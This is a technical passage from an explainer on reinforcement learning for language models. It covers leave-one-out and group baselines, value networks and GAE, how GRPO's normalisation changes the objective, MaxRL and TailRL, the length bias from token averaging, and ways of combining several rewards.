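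$$\tfrac12\,(r_i-r_j)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_j\mid x)\big)$$

which raises the better answer and lowers the worse one. In the group above, three of the six pairs compare the correct answer with a wrong one, and the other three contribute nothing.

If all the rewards in a group are equal, no pair contributes to the gradient, so it is zero. With a pass rate of 30%, this happens to about a quarter of groups of four. With a pass rate of 1%, four samples are all wrong 96% of the time, and even 64 samples are all wrong 53% of the time. RLOO's gradient is still correct on average, because the groups with mixed results make up for the others, but the answers in the uniform groups don't contribute to the update. A baseline from outside the group avoids this. With a baseline of 0.3, for example, four wrong answers would each have an advantage of −0.3.

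### How many answers per prompt

With a fixed number of samples per step, developers can use many prompts with few answers each, or few prompts with many. For *B* prompts and *G* answers to each, Gong and colleagues derive the expected squared error of the leave-one-out gradient:

$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}$$

Here *c*₁ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts, and *c*₂ measures the noise that would remain with a perfect baseline. The last term is the price of estimating the baseline from a few answers. If *BG* is fixed, larger groups raise the first term and lower the last, so the error is smallest at

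$$G^*=1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$$

Partway through training, Gong and colleagues measured *c*₃/*c*₁ as 7 for converting numbers between bases, 291 for the school problems in GSM8K and 507 for a harder set of mathematics problems. The best group sizes for these ratios are about 4, 18 and 24. A group that is too large raises the squared error less than one that is too small. At the ratio measured for GSM8K, the squared error is 73% above its minimum for groups of two, 19% for groups of four and 10% for groups of 64.

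Zhou and colleagues compared using the group mean as a baseline with using the true value or no baseline, testing small Qwen2.5 models on 500 arithmetic questions. Using no baseline gave the largest error at every group size. The group mean was nearly as accurate as the true value with eight answers per prompt, and nearly indistinguishable from it with 32 or more.

The effect of group size on the trained model is harder to detect. When Zhou and colleagues trained on GSM8K, groups of 32 usually did best, but the differences between sizes were mostly within the noise of five runs. Gong and colleagues re-estimated the best size during training, which added 7–10% to the training time. On ten mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 45.1% with this method and 44.5% with the best fixed size, 64. But fixed groups of 32 scored 41.4%, below both 16 (44.2%) and 64. A smooth trade-off would not produce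 that dip, which suggests enough noise that chance could easily account for a lead of 0.6 points. The analysis also covers a simplified GRPO that omits division by standard deviation and answer length, the reuse of old samples and the KL penalty.

### Credit for single tokens

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so RLOO and GRPO give every token in an answer the same advantage. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", "of" gets as much credit as "Canberra". The false answer A starts with the same five words, but there "of" gets a negative advantage. These opposing contributions to the gradient cancel over many samples but add noise to each update.

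Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual method in early work on training with human feedback, addresses this with a *value network*, or critic, a second model that predicts the finished answer's reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. Suppose each word is one token. Before the first word, the correct prediction is 0.3. The word "The" rules out the refusal and raises the prediction to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The next four words leave it unchanged, and then "Canberra" raises it to 1 or "Sydney" lowers it to 0.

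*Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) builds each token's advantage from these changes. If *V*(*s_t*) is the prediction just before token *t*, then

$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The reward *r_t* is zero except at the last token, and the value after the last token is zero. (The general formula also discounts later rewards, but Lambert notes that language model training usually leaves this out.) The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much credit flows back from later changes. For answer B, the advantages are:

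| λ | The | capital | of | Australia | is | Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.039 | 0.078 | 0.156 | 0.313 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

When λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, so a token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at that token, as *TPPO* (2026) points out. The first word's advantage is then 0.7 if the answer ends in "Canberra" and −0.3 if it ends in "Sydney", which averages to 0.075. When λ is 0, its advantage is 0.075 every time, which is less noisy.

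This precision depends on accurate predictions. If the network always predicted 0.3, then with λ = 0 "Canberra" would get all the credit and "The" none, and in a long mathematical solution only the final token would get credit. With λ = 1 the prediction is only a baseline, so its errors add noise but no bias.

Long answers make the choice of λ delicate. With λ = 0.95 and 1,000 tokens, the actual outcome has a weight below 10⁻²² in the first token's advantage, and almost everything depends on the network's predictions. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, used a rule that moves λ closer to 1 as the answer gets longer:

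$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

where *H* is the number of tokens. With α = 0.5, the outcome's weight at the first token stays near 0.14 for any long answer.

Value networks often predict poorly. *VinePPO* (2024) reported that PPO's value network barely beat chance at ranking candidate reasoning steps. Its method replaces the network by sampling several completions of a partial answer from the policy and using their average reward as the value. This estimate is unbiased, and the method did better than PPO on mathematics, but generating the extra samples takes a lot of compute.

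More recent networks have the same weakness. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, finished partial solutions up to 256 times each and found that the chance of success often changed sharply within an answer while the network's predictions stayed almost flat. They trace part of the problem to the loss. The usual target at every token is the final reward *R*, and for an answer of *T* tokens with predictions *v_t* and mean prediction *v̄*, the squared error splits into two parts:

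$$\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The second part penalises any variation within the answer. With unlimited data, the true values would still minimise the average loss, so this penalty can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring tokens produce nearly identical gradients, which makes the predictions at those tokens more alike.

Their remedy is to train the network at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, with a fourth near the end of long ones. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks:

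| Starting model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | PPO with sparse value training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.0% | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.6% | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |

With the smaller model, three random points gave only 36.6%, so the spacing of the points seems to matter more than their number. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) instead uses a value model that generates text to reach its estimate. It reports that this beats an ordinary value network in the long run, and that both need fewer samples than methods without a value model.

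### Scores for steps and partial answers

A *process reward model* also gives finer credit, by scoring each step of a solution. A common rule subtracts a baseline from each step's reward, then sets a token's advantage to the sum of the results for its own step and every later one. Suppose a solution has a sound step followed by two wrong ones, with rewards of 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 after subtracting the baseline. Tokens in the three steps then have advantages of −0.5, −1 and −0.5. The sound step has a negative advantage because mistakes follow it. Counting only each step's own reward would avoid this, but would ignore the effect of early steps on later ones. Sums can also favour long solutions, since every extra step that scores above the baseline raises the total.

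Labelling steps takes a lot of work. In April 2026, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* described a way to score partial answers using only preferences between complete ones. Ordinary training leaves a reward model's outputs before the last token meaningless, so the new method adds two penalties for each answer, where *s_k* is the output at token *k* and *K* is the last token:

$$a\sum_{k<K}\big(s_k-\mathrm{sg}[s_K]\big)^2+b\sum_{k<K}\big(s_k-\mathrm{sg}[s_{k+1}]\big)^2$$

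The first moves each output towards the final score, and the second moves it towards the next output. The best prediction under either is the expected final score given the text so far, which a value network estimates.

Given only the first half of each answer in a pair, a standard reward model based on Qwen3 32B picked the better answer 60.1% of the time. Training with the penalties raised this to 88.9% and hardly changed accuracy on complete answers. When a list of Fibonacci numbers contained 10 instead of 8, a model trained this way lowered its score sharply at the wrong number.

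Training on labels for individual steps still seems to work better. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the penalties averaged 44.9, while a 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels averaged 78.3. The difference in size may explain part of the gap.

The same network can also serve as both reward model and value network in PPO. Keeping it frozen cut peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19%, with similar reward scores. A variant with a small trainable adapter produced answers that a judge rated about as good as those from ordinary PPO. One risk is that the frozen network predicts how the writers of its training data would continue an answer, while the policy may continue it differently.

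### Value networks against group averages

Early comparisons favoured the simpler estimators. Ahmadian and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters on learned preference rewards. With GPT-4 as the judge, RLOO's summaries beat the reference summaries 77.9% of the time, compared with 67.6% for PPO's. For dialogue with Llama 7B, the win rates were 64.1% for RLOO and 32.0% for PPO, but PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens and RLOO's 60.6, so that PPO run may have gone wrong. Lowering λ in PPO also steadily reduced the reward. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a pretrained policy already concentrates its probability on a few tokens, so there is little noise for a value network to remove.

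Wei and colleagues made a much broader comparison in November 2026, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They used the same policy objective for PPO and GRPO and varied the *batch size*, the number of sampled answers per update. Their explanation starts from the angle between an estimated gradient and the true one. For a batch of *B* answers, the cosine of this angle, which is 1 for a perfect direction, is roughly

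$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where *c* is the cosine for an unlimited batch and ν is the amount of noise. A value network with λ below 1 lowers ν, but its mistakes also lower *c*, and no number of samples can repair that. Suppose that *c* is 0.8 and ν is 500 with a value network, and that they are 1 and 4,000 with group averages. The value network is better with 100 answers (0.33 against 0.16) and worse with 10,000 (0.78 against 0.85). The two are equal at about 5,700.

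Training runs broadly followed this pattern. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, while GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO at 1,024 and 4,096. With λ close to 1, PPO lost its lead, but GRPO did not overtake it.

GRPO needs larger batches to catch up with PPO on longer tasks. In Pendulum, a simulated control task, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its value network at a batch size of 4 when episodes had 5 actions, 256 when they had 25, and 65,536 when they had 200. Wei and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B as an agent that runs commands in a terminal for up to 64 turns. PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048, though each setting had only one training run.

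A value network also requires computation. In the terminal task, PPO with 128 answers per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 answers, GRPO matched PPO while using 18–29% less computation. These figures may overstate how well PPO performs, because its value network had access to information hidden from the policy. This information included the grading tests and target state in the terminal task, and the reference answer and a worked solution in mathematics.

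## How score normalisation changes what is maximised

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes some prompts count more than others, and so changes what training maximises. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the pass rate is *p*, the standard deviation of a large group is close to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), and the expected gradient is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big)$$

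GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √*p* over the prompts, not the average pass rate.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular methods follow this pattern. Each one raises the average of some increasing function *h*(*p*), and its gradient for a prompt is

$$\nabla h(p)=w(p)\,\nabla p,\qquad w(p)=h'(p)$$

Plain REINFORCE has *h*(*p*) = *p* and a weight of 1. Training only on correct samples, and dividing by the number of correct samples, approximates log *p*. Each correct answer *y* has a share π(*y*)/*p* of the probability of all correct answers, so the average of ∇log π over them is

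$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{p}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\nabla p}{p}=\nabla\log p$$

Dividing by the number of all samples instead would give REINFORCE again. The weights for a hard, a medium and an easy prompt are:

| Method | Function maximised | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | *p* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √*p* | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 |
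| Log-likelihood | log *p* | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |

In the worked example, *p* is 0.3 and the weights are 1, 2.18 and 3.33. Each weight multiplies the same gradient, (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06), so for a single prompt the methods differ only in step size. The log *p* weight, 3.33, gives (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2), which is the cross-entropy step towards B because B is the only correct answer. The choice of function matters when many prompts share the same parameters, because it determines how much each prompt contributes to the update.

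### Easy and hard prompts

A prompt's influence on the update depends on ∇*p* as well as its weight, and ∇*p* is small when *p* is close to 0 or 1. Suppose that each prompt's pass rate depends on one logit, so that its gradient is *p*(1 − *p*). REINFORCE then takes a step of 0.25 on the medium prompt and 0.01 on the hard and easy ones. GRPO's steps are 0.50 and 0.10, so its step on the medium prompt is 5 times as large as on the others, instead of 25 times. With log *p*, the step is 1 − *p*, which is 0.99 for the hard prompt, 0.50 for the medium one and 0.01 for the easy one.

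GRPO's extra weight on easy prompts comes from its treatment of rare mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the advantage of a correct answer as √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and that of a wrong answer as −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 1%, these are 9.95 and −0.10. At 99%, they are 0.10 and −9.95, so GRPO strongly penalises the occasional wrong answer to a question that the policy nearly always answers correctly. Implementations usually add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and Davis and Recht show that a larger constant brings GRPO closer to REINFORCE.

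Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this uneven weighting a difficulty bias. Their method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), drops the division by the standard deviation, which restores the average pass rate as the objective. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated the effect of the division on 215,608 mathematics problems, using pass rates measured from 64 attempts at each by Llama 3.1 8B. Problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the total gradient without the division, and 24.7% with the division and very large groups.

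Ordinary groups are too small to produce the full effect. At a pass rate of 5%, eight samples are all wrong 66% of the time, and GRPO's expected gradient is only 54% of its large-group value. Over the whole dataset, 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong and contribute no gradient. In a simulation with groups of eight, Bay and Yearick found that the division raised the share of the gradient on extreme problems only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

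In the same simulation, the pass rate on the hardest quarter of problems reached 0.99 with division by the standard deviation and 0.88 without it. Each problem had its own logit, so progress on one couldn't help or harm another, although it can in a language model. When rewards are 0 or 1, their standard deviation is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every step. The larger steps may explain part of the faster learning.

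### MaxRL

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue that log *p* is the natural objective for questions with a correct answer. It is what cross-entropy maximises in ordinary classification, where one can differentiate the probability of the right label directly. Their method, MaxRL, starts from a series for the logarithm:

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},\qquad \nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

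The probability that *k* samples all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which equals 1 − pass@*k*. REINFORCE keeps only the *k* = 1 term. Each further term adds (1 − *p*)^(*k*−1) to the weight, so in the worked example the weight grows as 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + … towards 3.33.

The change to the training program is small. With *N* samples, of which *K* are correct, REINFORCE and MaxRL compute

$$\hat g_{\text{REINFORCE}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x),\qquad \hat g_{\text{MaxRL}}=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

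and MaxRL makes no update when *K* is 0. If a group contains a correct answer, the MaxRL estimate equals ∇log *p* on average. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the expected weight is

$$w(p)=\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

which is also the sum of the first *N* terms of the series. Four samples in the worked example contain B 76% of the time, and the weight is 0.76/0.3 = 2.53.

Taking more samples therefore changes the objective. At a pass rate of 1%, the weight is 1 with one sample, 14.9 with 16 and 72.4 with 128, and it approaches 100 as the number of samples grows. With REINFORCE, the weight is always 1, and extra samples only reduce the noise.

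This is the same estimator that Davis and Recht analysed as training on correct samples. Tajwar and colleagues reduce its noise by subtracting the average of ∇log π over all *N* samples, whose expected value is zero. The advantage of each answer becomes its reward minus the group's average, divided by that average. For the group B, A, A and C, it is 3 for B and −1 for each of the others, compared with 1.73 and −0.58 in GRPO. (MaxRL also leaves out the subtraction when no answer is correct, which shortens the series by one term.)

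Tajwar and colleagues tested MaxRL in four settings:

- **ImageNet.** They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, with a reward of 1 for the right label. Here one can also train on the exact log-likelihood. REINFORCE made almost no progress from a low initial pass rate, even with many samples per image, while MaxRL closely followed exact training once it had enough samples.
- **Mazes.** A model with about 3 million parameters trained for 9,000 steps on a set of a million mazes, with 4 to 128 samples for each. MaxRL with 4 samples beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128, at every pass@*k* they measured.
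- **GSM8K.** A model with 360 million parameters trained for up to 50 passes over the same school mathematics problems. RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes, and their pass@*k* then fell far below that of the starting model. MaxRL learned more slowly but overtook them after about 30 passes, with a much smaller loss of pass@*k*.
- **Qwen3.** Base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or higher than GRPO's. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, it also improved pass@*k* over both GRPO and the starting model.

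With Qwen3, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to have the same chance of producing at least one correct answer. Users benefit only if a verifier can pick out that answer, which is realistic for Lean proofs and programs with good tests, but not for most questions.

### Does the choice of function matter?

Davis and Recht doubt that any of these functions has special merit, and see no reason to prefer one to *p* itself. If a model is flexible enough to solve every prompt, a policy that is always correct maximises all of them. They compare choosing among these functions to choosing between logistic and hinge loss in classification, where either can work better depending on the task.

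The functions can have different maxima when a policy cannot solve everything. Suppose a policy has two methods and must use them in the same proportions on two prompts. The first method always solves prompt 1 and never prompt 2, while the second solves prompt 2 half the time and never prompt 1. Always using the first method gives the highest average pass rate, 50%, and also maximises GRPO's function. Using each method half the time maximises the average of log *p*, with pass rates of 50% and 25%. This lowers the average pass rate to 37.5%. But with eight attempts at each prompt, the policy solves an average of 95% of the prompts at least once, compared with 50% if it always uses the first method.

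The functions also lead to different results when training stops before the maximum, as it does in practice. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, studies a family of weights that includes both REINFORCE and the log-likelihood:

$$w(p)=p^{-\gamma}$$

This is REINFORCE when γ = 0 and the log-likelihood when γ = 1. At γ = 0.5 it resembles GRPO on hard prompts but not on easy ones. Zheng derives an unbiased estimator for a finite number of samples. It multiplies the average of ∇log π over the correct answers by a factor that depends on how many answers are correct. If one of four answers is correct, the factor is 0.25 for γ = 0, 0.55 for γ = 0.5, 1 for γ = 1 and 2.5 for γ = 2. If all four answers are correct, the factor is 1 for all four values of γ.

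Zheng argues for comparing these objectives with steps of equal length, since a larger γ also makes the steps larger. For a short step with an exact gradient, the gradient of the average pass rate (γ = 0) raises that average fastest. If the goal is pass@*k*, harder prompts should get more weight. A larger γ also makes the gradient estimate noisier, because it amplifies groups with few successes. The best γ therefore depends on the measure of success, the current pass rates and the noise, and is not always 1. This analysis is theoretical, but it suggests that MaxRL's gains in pass@1 come from effects that build up over many steps, such as hard prompts becoming solvable.

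### Graded rewards

MaxRL needs rewards of 0 or 1. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to rewards anywhere between 0 and 1 by turning each possible threshold τ into a pass mark. If *p*(τ) is the probability that an answer scores above τ, the average reward is the area under *p*(τ). Their method, TailRL, takes the logarithm first:

$$\mathbb E[r]=\int_0^1 p(\tau)\,d\tau,\qquad J_{\text{TailRL}}=\int_0^1\log p(\tau)\,d\tau$$

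Under the earlier rubric, A scores 0.2, B scores 1 and C scores 0.5. Every answer exceeds thresholds below 0.2. Only B and C, with a combined probability of 0.5, exceed thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5, and only B, with probability 0.3, exceeds thresholds above 0.5. TailRL gives these three ranges weights of 1, 2 and 3.33. If rewards are only 0 or 1, the same answers exceed every threshold between 0 and 1, so TailRL becomes MaxRL.

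To estimate the gradient from samples, TailRL divides the credit for each threshold equally among the answers that exceed it. In the group B, A, A and C, all four answers share the first 0.2 of reward, so each gets 0.05. B and C share the next 0.3, and B alone gets the last 0.5. The totals are 0.70 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.05 for each A. Subtracting their average gives advantages of +0.45 for B, −0.05 for C and −0.20 for each A. Subtracting the average from the raw rewards would instead give +0.525, +0.025 and −0.275. TailRL therefore pushes the probability of C, the refusal, slightly down, while ordinary training pushes it slightly up.

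One experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B to make C++ programs faster. The reward was the speed-up factor if the rewritten program passed the tests, and zero if it failed. At the start of training, 74.4% of the answers were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the original program. More than 98% of their answers passed the tests, but their average reward stayed just below 1. The model trained with TailRL failed more often, but its average reward reached 2.92. With TailRL, the best of 1,024 attempts made a test program 7.7 times faster on average, while the other two methods produced no improvement.

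RLOO optimises the average reward directly, but TailRL achieved a much higher average, so RLOO got stuck at a poor solution. Davis and Recht's argument is about where the maximum is, and a shared maximum doesn't help if training stops improving long before reaching it. Ramasubramanian and colleagues found smaller differences where good answers were already common. In a maze task, RLOO and GRPO did about as well as TailRL when the starting model often found a shortest path, but they failed to learn reliably when the initial success rate was near 0.01%. With vision models trained to click on the right part of a screen, TailRL and RLOO had similar pass@1, but TailRL needed only 4 or 8 samples, depending on model size, to match RLOO's pass@1024.

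### One loss for every stage

The log-likelihood view also removes a formal boundary between supervised and reinforcement learning, because a MaxRL step is a cross-entropy step towards the policy's own correct answers. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) uses this to train on ordinary text, demonstrations and the policy's answers with one loss. Each token of text or demonstrations has a weight of 1. A correct answer from the policy has a weight of 1 divided by the measured pass rate, and a wrong answer has a weight of 0. REINFORCE fits the same correct answers but weights each prompt in proportion to its pass rate, so it learns mostly from prompts that the policy already solves.

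Training stages that use the same loss can overlap. Song and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on text and then on reasoning puzzles. The best mixed schedules reached higher final accuracy than the best conventional sequence of separate stages, including on puzzles larger than any in training. At intermediate computing budgets, however, separate stages were more accurate.

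They then trained a model with 760 million parameters on mathematics while mixing in up to 5% of general text, code and worked solutions. The mixture reduced the model's loss on held-out data of that kind, whereas conventional training increased it. However, accuracy on programming problems fell as the share of mixed-in data increased. They also compared the two reinforcement learning objectives at a share of 2%. The model trained with REINFORCE was more accurate on mathematics and forgot less, while the one trained with MaxRL was more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. This is the same trade-off as in the two-prompt example.

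### Averaging over tokens

Developers must also choose how to combine the gradients of single tokens. The policy gradient simply adds them up, but programs usually divide the sum by some length to keep the gradient's size manageable. For *G* answers with advantages *Aᵢ* and lengths |*yᵢ*|, the weight on each token is one of the following:

$$\text{within each answer: }\frac{A_i}{G\,|y_i|},\qquad \text{over the batch: }\frac{A_i}{\sum_j|y_j|},\qquad \text{by a fixed length: }\frac{A_i}{G\,L}$$

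If each word is a token and a special token marks the end, "I don't know" has 4 tokens and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has 7. For a batch with only these two answers, advantages of size 1 and a fixed length of 10, the weights are:

| Averaging | Each token of the 4-token answer | Each token of the 7-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Within each answer | 0.125 | 0.071 |
| Over the batch | 0.091 | 0.091 |
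| By a fixed length | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Averaging within each answer, as the original GRPO does, gives tokens in short answers more weight, so the update no longer follows the gradient of the average reward. Averaging over the batch gives all tokens equal weight, but that weight depends on the lengths of the other answers. If the longer answer had 60 tokens instead of 7, the weight on each token of "I don't know" would fall from 0.091 to 0.016. Dividing by a fixed length has neither effect, because it rescales every update by the same constant.

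Liu and colleagues point out that averaging within each answer creates a length bias. Per token, correct answers are reinforced more when they are short and wrong answers are penalised less when they are long, so the policy learns to be brief when it is right and long-winded when it is wrong. In the worked example, A (the falsehood) and C (the refusal) are both wrong. Dividing each advantage by the answer's length changes the gradient from (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06) to (−0.12, 0.21, −0.09), after rescaling to keep B's entry the same. This shifts some of the penalty from A to C only because C has fewer tokens.

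Liu and colleagues found the same bias as in GRPO in all five open-source implementations of PPO they examined. Each divided the loss by the answer's length, although PPO's published objective does not. They suggest that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every text fills a window of the same size.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by the standard deviation of the rewards and divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on competition mathematics with each method. Answers grew longer under both while the reward was rising. After the improvement slowed, they kept growing under GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter, and its accuracy was similar. Researchers had often taken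 growing length as a sign that a model was learning to reason, but these results show that the loss can cause some of the growth. Because Dr. GRPO changes both divisions at once, the comparison doesn't separate the length bias from the difficulty bias.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides more direct evidence about wrong answers. It compared two versions of a simpler fine-tuning method, and the version trained on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than the one trained only on correct answers. But the length bias doesn't seem to distort every comparison. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) examined how models learn from only correct or only wrong answers, and found the same performance trends after switching from GRPO to Dr. GRPO. *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, recommends Dr. GRPO for training runs in which answers keep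 getting longer without becoming more accurate.

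## Combining several scores

Developers usually want more than correctness from an answer, so they often train on several rewards at once. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used seven rewards to train models to write programs: format, valid syntax, compiling, running without errors, passing every test, resembling a reference solution, and speed. Chat models should be both helpful and harmless, and these goals can conflict because a refusal is harmless but seldom helpful.

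The usual method is a weighted sum, $r=\sum_k w_k r_k$. It assumes that a point of one reward is worth a fixed number of points of another, so the units matter. Suppose the designer of the worked example also wants short answers, and adds a reward of 1 for answers of at most five words. Only the refusal C earns it. With a weight of 0.5 on this length reward, the totals for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0.5, and the best policy always gives the correct answer B. If the length reward is instead minus the number of words, with the same weight, the totals are −3, −2 and −1.5, and the best policy always refuses.

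Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for which goals improve. If a small training step multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta s}$, where *s* is the total reward, the average of reward *k* changes by about

$$\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,s)$$

A goal therefore improves only if answers with higher totals also tend to score higher on that goal. This relationship can reverse during training. With a weight of 2 on the five-word reward, the totals for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2. The pass rate first rises from 0.30 to 0.32, because B's total is above the policy's average of 0.7. As C becomes more common, the average rises above B's total, and the pass rate then falls towards zero.

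Lu and Jiang saw similar declines when they trained models for accuracy, brevity and clarity with nine existing ways of combining rewards. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from its peak under nearly every method while answers became shorter and clearer. With Qwen3-1.7B, this happened only with the plain weighted sum. Their own method raises a reward's weight when its covariance gets too low. On the model and benchmark where they compared it with the plain sum, their method's final accuracy was 43.5%, against 35.8% for the plain sum, but still 10 points below its own peak.

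### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO complicates this further by standardising the total within each group of answers. Suppose a group has two answers, and each answer can earn two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second answer earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives (−1, 1) in both cases, so winning on two criteria counts no more than winning on one.

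Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, standardise each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\bar r_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The advantages are now (−1, 1) in the first case and (−2, 2) in the second. A final normalisation over the whole batch keeps the overall size stable without merging the two cases. Liu and colleagues compared this method with GRPO on tool calling, with rewards for correctness and format, and on mathematics, with rewards for correctness and for staying within 4,000 tokens:

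| Test and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Format or length goal met, GRPO | Format or length goal met, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 89.2% | 93.5% |
| AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 97.9% | 99.8% |
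| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 97.5% | 99.9% |

It is less clear that the collapse explains these gains. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation also separates the two cases, as (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1), yet the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained that way never learned the tool-calling format. Liu and colleagues also describe a group of three answers with correctness rewards (1, 1, 0) and format rewards (0, 0, 1). GRPO makes no update because the totals are equal, and Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would make one. But with equal weights, the standardised rewards are (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), which sum to zero for each answer.

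*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that, if the standard deviations are treated as constants, GDPO maximises a sum in which each reward has the weight $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$, which differs between prompts. If four answers have almost the same length score, dividing by the tiny standard deviation of those scores makes the advantages as large as if the scores differed widely. In the paper's tool-calling experiments, accuracy on new prompts with two rewards was 47.4% for GDPO and 47.9% for GRPO. With three rewards it was 44.6% for GDPO and 39.7% for GRPO, though GRPO's results varied much more between runs. With four rewards the methods were nearly equal. Hu and colleagues found almost identical averages on programming benchmarks for three of four model sizes, while GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest size, 7 billion parameters.

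Hu and colleagues keep the plain sum of the rewards and change only the divisor. In their example with three rewards, one reward accounts for 91% of the total's variance, so GRPO's divisor hardly depends on the other two. They instead divide by the square root of the summed correlations between rewards, which don't depend on the rewards' scales. This raised average accuracy by 0.8 to 4.2 points over GRPO.

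When rewards overlap, a weighted sum counts what they share more than once. Olaleye and colleagues tried removing the correlations between rewards before adding them, but this can give a reward a negative weight. With weights of 1 and 0.3, a weight turns negative when the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics run where the correctness and format rewards were nearly identical, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 because the policy learned to give correct answers in the wrong format.

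### Gates

A *gate* adds the second reward only if the answer has received the first. In the worked example, a gate on correctness gives the refusal no reward for being short, whatever the weight, while "It is Canberra" receives both rewards.

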